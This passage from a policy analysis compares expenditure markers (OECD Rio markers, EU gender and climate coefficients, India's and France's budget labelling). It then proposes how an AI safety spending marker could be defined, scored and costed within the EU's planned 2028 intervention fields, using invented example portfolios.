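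Programmes did better where the law spelled out what officials had to do. This suggests that detailed requirements work better than a general commitment to equality, though gender may already have received more attention in the programmes with such requirements.

The auditors recommended that the Commission track how much money supports gender equality and report on the results every year. The Commission first used its new scores for the 2021 budget, according to the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). This negotiating text would keep a version of the scores after 2027.

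The EU's scores of 2 and 1 resemble the DAC's. The EU divides the remaining spending into two groups. A 0 means the spending should have no significant effect on gender equality. A 0* ("zero star") means it will probably have a positive effect, but officials can't yet be sure. A fund for small businesses might get a 0* until its managers know how many of them belong to women.

The extra category, 0*, keeps officials from treating missing evidence as evidence of no effect. Unlike the DAC's empty field, it shows that an official has looked at the spending and is expected to return to it when better information is available.

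Officials may never collect the missing data, because doing so takes effort and they can leave the 0* in place indefinitely. In 2022 the European Court of Auditors examined how 11 EU programmes handled five shared priorities, including climate, biodiversity and gender. It found that gender equality was the least well covered, according to EUobserver's *Gender equality least-included goal in EU budget, auditors find*. Unlike climate and biodiversity, gender equality had no spending target, which gave officials less reason to exaggerate how much spending supported it, but also less reason to find out what the uncertain spending achieved.

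The Council describes the gender scores as based on a programme's objectives, whereas the EU now assigns climate coefficients by expected effect. Officials know a programme's objectives when they design it, so uncertainty about its effects shouldn't stop them from scoring it. The 0* score, which is used when effects are unclear, makes more sense if officials also consider effects, and it would be useful to know how they weigh effects against objectives.

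### A list of schemes in India, targets in Austria

India's finance ministry has published a gender budget statement alongside the national budget since 2005–06. In it, ministries group their schemes by the share of money they assign to women. Part A covers schemes entirely for women, and Part B covers those that assign at least 30 percent to them. Part C, added in 2024–25, covers those that assign less.

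For schemes in Part B, ministries are supposed to count only the portion for women. This is a form of component costing, and it avoids the problem of the Guyana programme only if the portion is accurate. Ministries have often entered round shares, such as 30 or 50 percent, without explaining how they arrived at them. Before Part C existed, they also had a reason to round up to 30 percent, because schemes that assigned a smaller share to women were not counted at all.

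In a well-known misclassification, the statement has listed the government's main rural housing programme in Part A, as if all of it were for women. The programme encourages women's ownership, which can give a wife more security, but couples may register a house in both names, and the whole family lives in it. Housing is expensive, so this adds a great deal to the total.

The statement mainly records how ministries have divided up a budget. India has also asked ministries to set up gender budget units that can influence the design of schemes, but the published total doesn't show whether they have done so.

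Austria relies more on targets. Since 2009 its constitution has required all levels of government to aim for equality between women and men in their budgets. Since 2013 each chapter of the federal budget has had up to five objectives, at least one of which should concern gender equality. Ministries choose measures and indicators for each objective and later publish a report on their progress.

Gender objectives bring in ministries that would have almost nothing to label. The Austrian finance ministry's gender objective for taxation has been a more equal division of paid and unpaid work between women and men. Taxes that affect this division are not spending, so they wouldn't appear in India's statement or the DAC's data.

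Austria's approach doesn't need an estimate of how much of each programme is for women, so ministries have no total to inflate. They can still cheat by choosing targets they expect to reach anyway. Parliament and auditors can judge whether a target is ambitious only if they know the subject well.

### Does gender budgeting change anything?

Evidence on the outcomes of gender budgeting is limited. In a 2016 IMF working paper, Janet Stotsky and Asad Zaman compared Indian states with and without it. States with gender budgeting made more progress towards equal enrolment of girls and boys in primary school, but the effects on government spending were unclear. The enrolment result is encouraging, but states chose whether to adopt gender budgeting, and those that cared more about girls' education may have made that progress anyway.

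The OECD cites a 2018 study by Switzerland's development agency, which found that aid projects achieved better results for gender equality when their initial analysis considered gender. The OECD calls this correlation "proven", but it doesn't show that the analysis caused the better results, because capable project managers are likely to both write better analyses and run better projects.

Grabowski and Essick found that projects with gender equality as their main aim met 73 percent of the OECD criteria on average, compared with 45 percent for the others. Staff probably follow the process more carefully when they already care about the aim, so the projects that would benefit most from a gender analysis may be the least likely to get a good one.

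A rise in the labelled share doesn't show how much projects have changed either. According to the OECD, the share of energy aid with gender equality objectives rose from 4 percent in 2014 to 49 percent in 2024. Some donors have clearly redesigned their projects. An EU energy programme in Botswana, for instance, set targets for training women in solar installation and energy management that were well above existing levels. But a component worth 1 percent of the budget is enough for a project to score 1, so donors could have produced most of the increase with small additions.

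Supporters can reply that small additions are worth having, and that producing a total was never the purpose. The OECD calls its marker a qualitative instrument and the money figures an estimate. It also insists that a score of 2 is no better than a 1, because governments need ordinary projects that take account of women as well as projects specifically for them. Similarly, The Brussels Times' *Gender mainstreaming has not yet been applied across the EU budget* reports that the auditors see gender budgeting as a way to understand how budget decisions affect equality, not just to fund equality initiatives.

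On this view, the Guyana programme is a success because women get training and apprenticeships they might not otherwise have had, and the programme's managers have to report how many of them find jobs. It matters little that a statistician in Paris records the cost of eight solar power stations as finance with gender equality objectives.

This defends the analysis and the indicators well, but the published totals less well. The OECD uses the totals to compare donors, and governments have set legal targets for the labelled share. The totals can also draw attention away from money that directly supports equality. Women's rights organisations have long received less than 1 percent of aid for gender equality, and their funding fell from $799 million in 2023 to $578 million in 2024. That drop is hard to see in the total because it is only about 0.3 percent of roughly $70 billion.

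The defence also assumes that staff follow the process, and Oxfam's check suggests that many don't, or at least leave no public record of it. Donors could test this with fairly little effort by comparing the first draft of each project with the version they approved. If the marker is helping staff design projects, the gender analysis should lead to changes in the design, so if only the wording changed, staff are probably writing the analysis to justify a score.

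## What would the EU's spending tags show about AI safety?

The EU plans to sort its whole budget into one list of several hundred standard activities from 2028. An official could use the list to find how much the EU spends on research into "artificial intelligence, data, robotics", but not how much of that is for safety. Under the current draft, the European Commission could add a safety category without a new law. Counting safety work the way the EU counts climate spending would probably require a legal amendment.

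### The recovery fund's digital tag

The EU has already tagged spending on technology. The law behind the Recovery and Resilience Facility required each government to devote at least 20 percent of its national plan to digital projects, as well as meeting the climate minimum. Officials calculated the digital share in the same way as the climate share, using a second set of coefficients, and a project could count towards both minimums.

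The tag covered digital spending in general, and research on digital technology counted in full. A grant for interpretability and a grant for software that writes advertisements would both correctly have counted at 100 percent. A government could therefore have met the 20 percent minimum without funding any safety work, and anyone looking for safety work would have had to read the descriptions of individual measures.

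Digital spending was sometimes hard to distinguish from other spending, as with Croatia's digital project for its water supply. Safety research is even harder to distinguish from other AI research.

### One list for the whole budget

The Commission proposed the new system in July 2025 to replace more than 5,000 performance indicators that officials can't add together, as well as rules spread over more than 50 programmes.

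National governments agreed on most of their position in June 2026. The Council of the European Union's *Partial mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026) keeps the basic design, in which officials give each activity the one intervention field that "best represents the substance of the activity financed". The American instruction to report computing research under the most specific area is similar, and both hide secondary aims.

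Each field has five coefficients, for climate mitigation, climate adaptation and resilience, biodiversity, the environment and social aims. The coefficients are set by field rather than by activity, so an official who chooses a field has also settled all five. The amounts come mainly from commitments, not payments.

There is no digital coefficient. Officials could still add up spending in the fields listed under digital technology, but they would miss digital work in other fields. The recovery fund's tag could partly count that work.

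The EU seems to have chosen which aims to tag based more on legal duties than on a judgement about which matter most. EU financial rules already mention tracking money for climate, biodiversity and gender equality, and the UN conventions on climate and biodiversity require reports. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2025) leaves other priorities, such as competitiveness and defence, to a separate "steering mechanism" for the budget and to the design of individual programmes. It also warns that spending targets across the whole budget can make it harder to respond to new needs. So the Commission would be more likely to treat AI safety as a priority to steer money towards than as an aim with its own coefficients. It could do this without a tag, but it would then be hard to tell whether the steering had worked.

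For gender equality, governments would score each field within a planned measure according to its objectives and justify the score. Two AI projects in the same field could therefore have different gender scores, although their climate coefficients would have to be the same.

The new gender scores drop the current 0*, which marks measures whose effects are unclear. If a government has a good reason for not assessing a measure when it submits its plan, the measure gets a 0, which the government must revise or confirm when it next amends the plan. A 0 could therefore mean either that officials expect no substantial contribution or that they haven't assessed the measure yet, which makes the new scores less useful as data than the current ones.

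### Where AI projects would go

The list has 15 digital fields outside research. They cover networks, the deployment of technologies such as AI and cloud computing, and legal reforms. All 15 have a coefficient of 0 for all five aims. The ten digital research fields are less uniform:

| Subject | Research field | Deployment field |
|---|---|---|
| AI, data and robotics | 0 for every aim | 0 for every aim |
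| Supercomputers and quantum computing | 0 for every aim | 0 for every aim |
| Cloud and edge computing | 40% for mitigation | 0 for every aim |
| Digital twins (detailed computer models of real things) | 40% for mitigation | 0 for every aim |
| Cybersecurity | 40% for adaptation | 0 for every aim |
| Other emerging digital technologies | 40% for adaptation | 0 for every aim |

None of these fields names AI safety. AI research (field 344) gets zeros only because the Council doesn't expect it to contribute to the five aims, and safety isn't one of them. The zeros don't mean that anyone has judged the research unsafe or useless.

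Of the three invented projects in the opening section, the €2 million interpretability grant fits field 344, where it would be indistinguishable from other AI research. The €10 million robotics project belongs there too, since robotics and AI share a field. This improves on the American system in one respect, because the AI total would at least include the project's safety tests, but it would also include the rest of the €10 million.

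Splitting the robotics project into separately costed components wouldn't help, because the draft has no separate field for software testing. The draft allows a measure in a national plan to contain several activities, each with its own field and share of the money. But if a government listed €9 million for building the robot and €1 million for testing its software, both would go into field 344.

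The €100 million computing facility could plausibly go under the field for deploying supercomputers or the one for research infrastructure. Neither field would separately record the €2 million of computing time that goes to safety evaluations. One indicator for supercomputers measures "high-performance computing capacity for AI applications", so the EU may eventually know how much computing power it has provided for AI, but not how much of it researchers used for safety evaluations.

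Some safety work would be classified outside the AI fields. Officials could reasonably put a trial of whether a diagnostic system fails on unusual patients under health research, and a tool for detecting faked videos under countering disinformation. A study of how people come to rely on chatbots might go under social sciences. All three fields count at 40 percent towards social aims, so the same kind of work could count as social spending or not at all, depending on the sector it came from.

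The indicators for field 344 wouldn't fill the gap either. They include publications, citations, patents, jobs and private investment. A project that found a dangerous flaw in a widely used model might do well on citations, but so might one that made the model more powerful. For deploying cybersecurity, by contrast, the EU would count the organisations that had improved their protection. That measure at least concerns security, though it doesn't show how much the protection improved.

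### Cybersecurity research as climate spending

The strangest coefficient in the digital list is the 40 percent for cybersecurity research. It matters because of a proposed target: at least 35 percent of the budget for 2028–34 should go to climate and environmental aims. Officials would use only the highest of three coefficients for each activity:

counted amount = cost × highest of the mitigation, adaptation and environment coefficients

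Taking the highest of the three coefficients avoids double counting, but it lets one generous coefficient raise the total by itself. The coefficients for cybersecurity research are 0, 40 and 0 percent, so €100 million of it would count as €40 million of climate and environmental spending, while the same amount of AI research would count as zero.

The target and this rule are still open, as the square brackets around them in the Council's text mean that governments excluded them from the June mandate. The draft would also exclude "defence and security spending", which it doesn't define, from the total that officials use to calculate the 35 percent. If that term covered cybersecurity research, the €40 million might not count at all.

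A 40 percent coefficient is supposed to mean that an activity makes a "non-marginal, positive contribution" to the climate aim. The Council's text doesn't explain how cybersecurity research does so. The column is called "adaptation and resilience", so officials may have been thinking of resilience in general, or of protecting power grids that also have to survive storms. Neither reading explains why the deployment field has a coefficient of 0, since installing the protection should count at least as much as studying it.

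This affects AI safety because the two subjects overlap. Suppose researchers spend €5 million on stopping attackers from manipulating an AI model through its inputs. An official could reasonably classify this as either AI research or cybersecurity research. Classifying it as cybersecurity research would add €2 million to the climate and environment total, while classifying it as AI research would add nothing.

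The official may also have a reason to prefer the second. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Regulation* (2025) would require the EU's research programme to spend at least 40 percent of its money on climate and environmental aims. The Council's text keeps this figure, also in brackets. Cybersecurity research has a coefficient of 40 percent, so it exactly meets the target. AI research has a coefficient of zero, so the programme would need about €67 million of research that counts in full to offset every €100 million spent on AI. If officials, even without cheating, settled borderline cases in favour of cybersecurity, a count of AI research would miss some of the work on making AI secure.

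Frontier research, the EU's term for basic research at the edge of a subject, creates a similar problem. Its field counts at 40 percent for mitigation, adaptation and the environment, whatever the research is about. This may be a rough guess at an average across all the sciences, but it produces odd results for single projects:

| Invented project | Cost (€m) | Possible field | Climate and environment amount (€m) |
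|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability grant | 2 | AI research | 0 |
| | | Frontier research | 0.8 |
| Computing facility | 100 | Supercomputer deployment | 0 |
| | | Research infrastructure | 40 |

The draft allows officials, where appropriate, to move a project from the frontier research field to a more specific one when they learn more about it, but doesn't require them to. Interpretability research could therefore easily stay in a field that doesn't mention AI. Moving the interpretability grant would make the AI total more accurate and reduce the climate and environment total by €0.8 million.

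### A new field or a new aim

There are two ways to make safety visible in this system, and they need different legal procedures.

The easier one is to add an intervention field, such as "AI safety and evaluation". Article 8(4) of the draft would let the Commission add fields through a delegated act, a measure it adopts itself using powers granted by a law. The Commission would first have to consult experts from every member country. The Parliament and the Council would then have two months to object, or three if either asked for more time.

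The Commission could use this power only to adapt the list to changes in what the budget funds. A new EU programme for testing AI models would clearly qualify. If the EU just kept funding the safety research already inside field 344, someone could object that nothing had changed. The power also only allows the Commission to add fields and indicators, so the Commission apparently couldn't use it to correct the 40 percent for cybersecurity research.

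The other way is to make AI safety an aim with its own column of coefficients. Article 8(1) names climate, the environment, biodiversity and social policy as the aims that have coefficients, and the Commission's power to add fields doesn't cover that list. Adding a safety column therefore appears to require amending the regulation, which the Parliament and the Council would both have to approve. This is an inference from the wording, since the draft doesn't discuss adding an aim.

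A column also wouldn't work without new fields. Suppose the EU spends €1 billion in field 344, of which €50 million is for safety. The field's safety coefficient could only be 0, 40 or 100 percent, which would give a safety total of zero, €400 million or €1 billion, all far from the true figure. With a separate safety field, officials could get the €50 million figure directly, provided they had put the right projects in it.

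For research entirely about safety, a new field would do most of what a column could do, with much less legal effort. It would work less well for mixed projects. Officials would have to split the robotics project into two activities before the €1 million of testing could go into the new field, and they would probably never split off the computing time. A score like the gender one would suit these cases better because it depends on a project's purpose and leaves its field unchanged. But the gender scores have their own article in the draft, so a safety score would presumably need one too.

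A new field would not guarantee a published spending total. The Commission would have to set up a public website by January 2028, showing results by programme and field, and the contribution to each policy aim by programme. But the draft's description of the website doesn't specifically require it to show the amount of money in each field, so journalists or researchers might have to add it up from the records of individual projects.

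### What negotiators could still change

It would be simplest to add a safety field before the regulation becomes law, while the list of fields can still change. The Council has already added fields, including one for improving girls' and women's access to education in science and technology. It also split one of the Commission's fields in two, separating research infrastructure from frontier research. Separating AI safety from the rest of field 344 would be the same kind of change. The hard part would be getting negotiators to agree on what belongs in the new field.

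They may not want a longer list. The Commission has promised to cut administrative costs by at least 25 percent, and a longer list would raise them slightly. Existing coefficients have also proved hard to change. The Court of Auditors published an opinion on the proposal in March 2026, and the Council's June text refers to it but still counts 40 percent of ordinary income support for farmers and 100 percent of spending on new railways as climate spending. The auditors had rejected both coefficients in earlier reports.

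The Council wants the Commission to issue three sets of guidance by 1 November 2026, covering gender scores, avoiding environmental harm, and calculating the indicators. The draft contains no request for guidance on choosing between neighbouring fields, such as AI and cybersecurity research. Officials in different programmes could therefore classify the same kind of safety project differently without breaking the rules.

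If the list stays as it is, the Commission could add a field only from 1 January 2028, when the new system is due to start. A delegated act would not apply retroactively, so safety projects already in field 344 would probably stay there. Any safety total would then be too low in its first years, and a later rise could partly reflect new projects entering the right field.

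## How could a safety marker be defined and scored?

No government is known to use a safety marker, but most of its design could be taken from older expenditure markers. The most workable design is probably to score each grant or project by its stated aim, as the Rio markers do, and to record separately how much of its budget pays for safety work. Without the budget figure, the reported total depends mostly on how officials convert scores into money. In a hypothetical €100 million portfolio, €18 million of safety work can be reported as anything from €10 million to €90 million.

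### What should carry the label?

France's green budget, an annex to the annual finance bill, identifies state spending that helps or harms the environment. According to *Green Budgeting in France* (Adam and Muller, 2024), officials rate each "budgetary action", a subdivision of a ministry's programme, by what most of its money pays for. This keeps the work manageable but can miss small items. For example, petrol for ministry cars in Paris ought to count as harmful, because electric cars could do the same job, but officials can't always identify it within an action.

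The French rule would also miss safety tests that make up a small part of a robotics programme, and the EU's intervention fields have much the same drawback.

The draft marker would therefore apply to single grants and projects. This would require many more scoring decisions. A research council that awards 3,000 grants a year would have to score each one, although its staff already read the proposals and could quickly score most of them 0.

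When a government gives a lump sum to a national laboratory or an international body, there may be no project to score. In its 2015 instructions, the OECD suggested asking charities and pooled funds how they spend their money and attributing the relevant share to each donor. It had not yet worked out whether this was feasible, but it already did something similar for development banks. Under this method, if a laboratory reported that 35 percent of its spending went on AI safety, a government that gave it €20 million would record €7 million of AI safety spending.

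### Stated aim or expected effect?

I4CE, a French institute that studies the economics of climate change, argues that environmental tagging should consider a measure's expected outcomes as well as its intention. This works fairly well for insulation or railways because engineers can estimate how much carbon they save.

Scoring spending by its expected effect would work badly for AI safety research. Specialists disagree about whether interpretability, for instance, will ever let anyone reliably detect a dangerous model, so an official scoring it would be guessing. According to Adam and Muller, French officials leave most digital spending unrated because scientists disagree about its effect on the environment. The same rule would probably leave most AI safety spending unrated too.

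The draft therefore relies on the stated aim, but asks applicants to explain how the work would serve it. As with adaptation aid, the wording of a proposal could then affect its score. When a project ends, funders could also record what it found in a separate field, without changing the original score. After some years, they would know which kinds of stated aim tend to produce results.

### A draft definition

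Published research agendas overlap a good deal. Kraprayoon names three areas for American public funding: the science of how AI systems behave and how to evaluate them, the security of AI hardware and infrastructure, and the study of AI agents (models that act autonomously). The evaluations include tests for deception and dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and weapons design. The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities (2025), which came out of an international conference, divides the field into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems once they are in use.

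The International AI Safety Report 2026 sorts the risks themselves into misuse, malfunctions and wider effects on society, such as lost jobs. A marker that covered all of these would have to include retraining schemes and perhaps unemployment benefits, which would dwarf everything else. The draft leaves out the wider effects:

*An activity is safety-related if it aims to understand, measure or reduce harm from AI systems that behave in ways their developers did not intend, or that people misuse, steal or tamper with.*

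The word "activity" covers test standards, computing time for evaluations and a regulator's inspectors as well as research. A study of chatbots that make their users dependent would also qualify, because the harm comes from how the system behaves.

To score 1 or 2, an activity would have to meet four criteria:

1. Its documents name a type of AI system and describe how that system could cause harm.
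2. They state that understanding, measuring or reducing this harm is an aim.
3. At least one task with an identifiable cost serves the aim and goes beyond legal requirements and routine product testing.
4. The funder will receive a result that an outsider could check, such as a failure rate or a test method, even if the result is embarrassing.

The requirements to describe the harm and state the aim are adapted from the Rio adaptation marker. The rule about legal requirements comes from the OECD's list of signs that a score should be 0, and the checkable result replaces the indicator in the gender criteria.

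Under the rule about legal requirements, a new law could lower the safety total even as safety practice improved. If a law began requiring hospitals to test diagnostic AI on unusual patients, a publicly funded project that had scored 1 for such tests would drop to 0. Without the rule, though, every AI project that obeyed the law could claim a score. It is probably better to keep the rule and publish a note whenever a change in the law affects the total.

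Having outsiders check results is awkward for research on weapons or on flaws that attackers could exploit. In those cases, an auditor with security clearance could do the checking.

The definition would also become outdated. Kraprayoon proposes that the White House science office and the National Science Foundation publish an annual survey of progress in AI assurance and security, including which problems matter most. Officials could use such a survey to update a list of examples, much as the OECD does with its indicative table. They could leave the definition itself unchanged so that totals from different years remain comparable.

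### How many scores?

A yes-or-no label would be simplest, but it would treat a grant wholly for safety the same as spending on a robot that includes a few extra safety tests. France uses a five-point environmental scale, from −1 to 3. Spending with an explicit environmental aim scores 3, and spending that helps indirectly scores 2. Spending that helps in the short term but may lock the country into a technology for too long scores 1, labelled "favourable but controversial". Neutral spending scores 0 and unfavourable spending scores −1.

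The draft keeps the three Rio scores because adding more would give officials more boundaries to disagree about, and the French report mostly reduces its marks to colours anyway. If nobody has examined an activity, the field is left empty.

Until 2021, according to Adam and Muller, a neutral mark in France could mean either that spending had no significant impact or that officials had no information. France now lists unrated spending separately. In the 2024 budget bill, this included €48.5 billion of support for local government, which was unrated because ministries can't know precisely how local authorities use the money.

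### Where AI safety ends

These invented pairs show how the draft would apply to some borderline subjects, assuming the documents for the projects in the middle column meet all four criteria.

| Subject | Could score 1 or 2 | Would score 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Measuring when a driverless car fails to see pedestrians in fog | Making a photo app more accurate on blurred pictures |
| Fairness | Testing whether recruitment software rejects qualified women | Making recruitment software faster |
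| Cybersecurity | Preventing the theft of a powerful model | A new firewall for a university's email |
| AI that makes other things safer | Studying what happens when an AI bridge inspector misses a crack | Building the AI bridge inspector |
| Alignment | Testing whether a model hides its mistakes from its supervisors | Training a model to format spreadsheets as users prefer |

Robustness means that a system keeps working in unfamiliar or hostile conditions. Nearly all engineers want their systems to make fewer errors, so most machine-learning research could qualify unless applicants had to describe a harm. Even with that rule, a driverless car and a photo app might rely on the same mathematics. A theorist who studies robustness in general could get a 0 or a 2 depending on how the proposal states its purpose, and a marker based on stated aims can't avoid this.

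Fairness qualifies under the draft because discrimination by recruitment software is harmful behaviour that its developers presumably didn't intend. Some would object that a government worried about losing control of powerful AI should not be able to meet its commitments by auditing recruitment software. Others would find it strange to leave out a harm that is already happening. The two groups disagree about priorities, so changing the draft's wording won't resolve their disagreement.

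Officials could record the type of harm in a second field and publish a total for each type. Anyone who prefers a narrower definition could then subtract the fairness projects, but nobody could add them if officials had never labelled them.

The draft's test for cybersecurity spending is based on a distinction used in aid. The OECD separates protection against disasters in general from adaptation to climate change by asking what causes the hazard. Strengthening a hospital against earthquakes is disaster protection but not adaptation, while protecting it from floods can be both. For AI, the equivalent question is whether an attack could make an AI system cause harm or let people who would misuse a dangerous system obtain it.

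Kraprayoon's agenda includes protecting model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone who copies them can run the model. Protecting weights would pass this test, but it also guards the developer's trade secrets, so a public grant for it could score 1 or 2 depending on why the government paid.

AI that makes other things safer, such as a system that inspects bridges, is usually easy to exclude because it doesn't protect people from AI. But some defences do protect people from AI used by others, such as software that finds security holes before attackers can exploit them with AI tools. If all such defences counted, much of ordinary cybersecurity, vaccine research and fraud prevention could qualify for a safety score.

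Under the draft, a defence would qualify only if its documents showed how AI changes the threat and how the project responds to that change. A general vaccine fund would not qualify just because someone might use AI to design a virus. A determined applicant could still write the required explanation, so it would be important to count only the part of the budget that responds to AI.

Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people want, is the most awkward case because success also makes a model more useful. One common method is to train a model to produce more of the kind of answers that people rate highly. This can make a chatbot less likely to give dangerous advice, and it also makes the chatbot a better product. An official can ask whether the government would have funded the work without the safety aim, but the answer doesn't show whether the work lowers risk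 overall.

A version of the French label "favourable but controversial" would suit AI safety research that might also speed up the development of more powerful systems. But interpretability, evaluation and robustness research might all deserve the label, and if almost every project had it, it would convey very little.

The marker should include safety work that companies would pay for themselves, because testing a driverless car in fog is still safety work if the manufacturer would have done it anyway. Kraprayoon argues that companies will fix failures that drive away customers, but are likely to neglect expensive basic research and problems that arise when many agents interact. This is a good argument about where public money is most needed, but not a good reason to exclude other safety work from the marker.

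### Four totals from one portfolio

Suppose a government divides €100 million between four activities. One is a robotics programme that includes €3 million of safety testing, and another is a computing facility that provides €5 million worth of safety evaluations.

| Activity | Score | Full cost | Principal only | Component costing | 40% coefficient | Full cost of scores 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
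| Interpretability research | 2 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Robotics | 1 | 30 | 0 | 3 | 12 | 30 |
| Computing facility | 1 | 50 | 0 | 5 | 20 | 50 |
| Chip subsidy | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 100 | 10 | 18 | 42 | 90 |

The €10 million for principal objectives is what the government spends on activities that exist because of safety. It is useful for tracking the size of the dedicated research field, and officials can't raise it by adding small safety components to large projects. But it leaves out €8 million of other safety work, so it can't be used as the total for safety spending.

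Component costing gives €18 million, the closest figure to what safety work costs. A parliament could use it to check whether agencies had moved money to safety, as Kraprayoon suggests. The figure doesn't show whether the robot's designers took safety seriously in the other €27 million of their budget. Two countries can compare their figures only if they divide shared costs the same way.

The 40 percent coefficient gives €42 million, more than twice the cost of the safety work. It is simple to apply because officials need only a score and a total budget for each activity. The resulting figure could support a rough comparison between countries with similar kinds of projects, but it does not measure how much money was spent on safety.

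The full-cost figure of €90 million measures how much public AI money goes to activities with some safety aim. A minister could accurately say that safety is an aim in 90 percent of the portfolio, but not that the government spends €90 million on safety.

The four figures also react differently when something changes:

| Change to the original portfolio | Principal only | Component costing | 40% coefficient | Full cost |
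|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 18 | 42 | 90 |
| Safety evaluations double to €10 million within the same facility budget | 10 | 23 | 42 | 90 |
| The facility costs €20 million more, with no extra safety work | 10 | 18 | 50 | 110 |
| An official scores the facility 0 | 10 | 13 | 22 | 40 |
| An official scores the interpretability research 1 | 0 | 18 | 36 | 90 |

Only component costing counts the extra evaluations. With a coefficient, the total rises by €8 million if the building runs over budget but stays the same if researchers do twice as much safety work in it. A government would therefore learn little from the coefficient about whether it was doing more for safety, even if it applied the same one every year.

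Unlike the other methods, component costing is also unaffected by disagreement about whether an activity is a 1 or a 2. It still depends on somebody noticing the facility.

### Costing the safety part

Tasks that exist only for safety are the easiest to cost. Suppose the robotics programme pays €1.6 million to engineers who only do safety tests and €0.9 million for a test hall that only they use. Both amounts count in full. The engineers also run simulations on a computer that the whole programme shares, and their share of its cost, based on usage records, is €0.5 million. These three amounts make up the €3 million. If other staff used the test hall half the time, only half its cost would count.

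The cost of a safer design is harder to work out than the cost of a separate test. The French method helps here because it rates spending against an imagined alternative. For transport, Adam and Muller use the private car with a combustion engine as the alternative. For the robot, it could be the ordinary version of the same part. If control software that engineers can inspect costs €4 million and ordinary software would have cost €3.5 million, the safety spending is €0.5 million. The ordinary price is an estimate, however, and a team that wanted a larger safety figure could choose a low one.

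The cost of safety evaluations at a computing facility can be counted as a proportional share of the facility's cost or as the extra cost of running them. If evaluations take up a tenth of the hours at a €50 million facility, their share is €5 million. If they run at night on machines that would otherwise be idle, the extra cost might be little more than the electricity. The extra cost is better for deciding whether to run another evaluation, but the proportional share is better for comparing programmes because it includes the cost of the machines. The draft would use the proportional share and publish the number of hours beside it.

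One advantage of computing over climate projects is that facilities usually log who uses their machines, so an auditor can compare the claimed share with the record. There is no similar log of how much of the cost of rebuilding a house went to flood protection. The disputes over development banks' adaptation figures suggest that access to the underlying records matters as much as the method.

The main drawback is the staff time required, which may not be worth spending on a small grant. An alternative is to estimate the safety share in detail for a random sample of grants and apply the average to the rest. France already uses something like this for some items, such as general building renovation, which it treats as 23 percent green (Martini 2025, *France's Green Budget for 2026*).

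In the invented portfolio, safety work accounts for €8 million, or 10 percent, of the €80 million for the robotics and computing activities. A 10 percent coefficient would give the correct total of €18 million. Coefficients therefore need not be misleading if governments derive them from their own projects and recalculate them every few years. There is no reason to expect the 40 percent coefficient from climate policy to fit AI, although borrowing it would save governments that work.

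### Should risky spending get a negative score?

None of the four totals distinguishes the chip subsidy from spending unrelated to AI risk. Some people believe that subsidising chips raises the risk by helping companies build powerful systems sooner. France's green budget shows how a government could make this distinction.

France rates spending against six environmental aims, including climate, water and biodiversity. An item is "unfavourable" if it harms at least one aim and helps none, and "mixed" if it helps some and harms others (Institut Avant-garde, 2025). Reduced fuel taxes for farmers, hauliers and residents of the overseas territories are unfavourable. Adam and Muller put the cost of these reductions at €4.2 billion. A subsidy for scrapping old cars is mixed, because newer cars pollute less but the scrapped ones become waste.

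The best argument for copying this is that it reveals hidden costs. A tax break isn't spending in the usual sense, and few people would look for it in an environmental report. A similar AI report might list tax breaks for data centres beside the government's safety grants. The mixed label would also suit some AI policies. If a government paid for a model and published its weights, independent researchers could study it more closely, but criminals could remove its safeguards.

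France's environmentally unfavourable spending fell from €26.1 billion in 2023 to €8.1 billion in 2025, according to Institut Avant-garde. This mostly reflects the end of crisis spending rather than a change in environmental policy. Most of the fall came from exceptional measures to protect consumers, which Adam and Muller show shrinking from €17.9 billion in the 2023 budget to €2.2 billion in the 2024 bill. Vie publique, a French government information site, likewise attributes the most recent fall mainly to the end of emergency measures such as the cap on energy prices.

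People also dispute how much spending is harmful. An amendment in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, contrasts an official estimate of €19.9 billion for 2023 with €67 billion from Réseau Action Climat, a network of environmental groups. Its sponsors also accuse the government of changing its method to reclassify neutral spending as green. Another amendment cites the national audit office's complaint that only about 10 percent of budget spending gets an environmental rating. Martini makes a similar criticism of the 2026 edition, which classes 91 percent of spending as neutral or irrelevant.

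France has since set a target based on the ratings. A 2023 law calls for a 30 percent cut, between the 2022 and 2027 budgets, in the ratio of unfavourable spending to favourable and mixed spending. A government can lower this ratio without cutting anything harmful, either by spending more on green projects or by reclassifying existing spending. If unfavourable spending were €10 billion and favourable and mixed spending totalled €40 billion, moving €2 billion from unfavourable to mixed would lower the ratio from 25 to 19 percent. That would achieve almost four fifths of the required cut without changing what the money paid for.

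Negative scores would be harder to defend for AI than for the environment, mainly because AI risk has no equivalent of a tonne of carbon. The French government's *Rapport sur l'impact environnemental du budget de l'État* (2023) can estimate the cost of avoiding emissions through electric-car subsidies or home insulation. Nobody can do this for AI risk, and people disagree about whether much of the spending raises or lowers it. The chip subsidy might speed up dangerous systems, but it might also move production to a country with stricter rules, and safety researchers need chips too. If officials followed France's practice when scientists disagree, they would leave the subsidy unrated.

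Military spending would be another problem. France assumes that the state will always have an army, so it rates military equipment as neutral unless a greener alternative could do the same job. Adam and Muller give the example of fighter jets, which have no electric version. Most military AI systems would be neutral under this rule, including some that many people consider especially dangerous. Without the rule, the officials running the marker would be judging defence policy, which ministries would probably not allow for long.

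A list of excluded activities would be a more modest option than a negative score. The OECD's advice against giving fossil-fuel projects mitigation scores is a precedent. An AI list could exclude the development of autonomous weapons, for example, so that a weapons programme could not earn a safety score by adding some tests. The list would have to be short to win agreement, and the safety total would leave out any useful testing inside excluded programmes. Exclusions would matter most if governments counted full costs, because a €500 million weapons programme with €2 million of tests could then add the whole €500 million to the safety total. With component costing, it could add only €2 million.

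The draft therefore has no negative score, but it would require governments to publish their total AI spending next to the safety figure. France shows why this should be compulsory. A press release for the 2026 budget, Direction générale du Trésor's *Publication de la stratégie pluriannuelle des financements de la transition écologique* (2025), announces €45.8 billion of spending that helps the environment in at least one respect, but gives no figure for unfavourable spending, which Martini puts at €5 billion. In the invented budget, readers would see that €18 million of the €100 million goes to safety, and could judge the remaining €82 million without an official score.

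## Which weaknesses would a safety marker inherit, and what could limit them?

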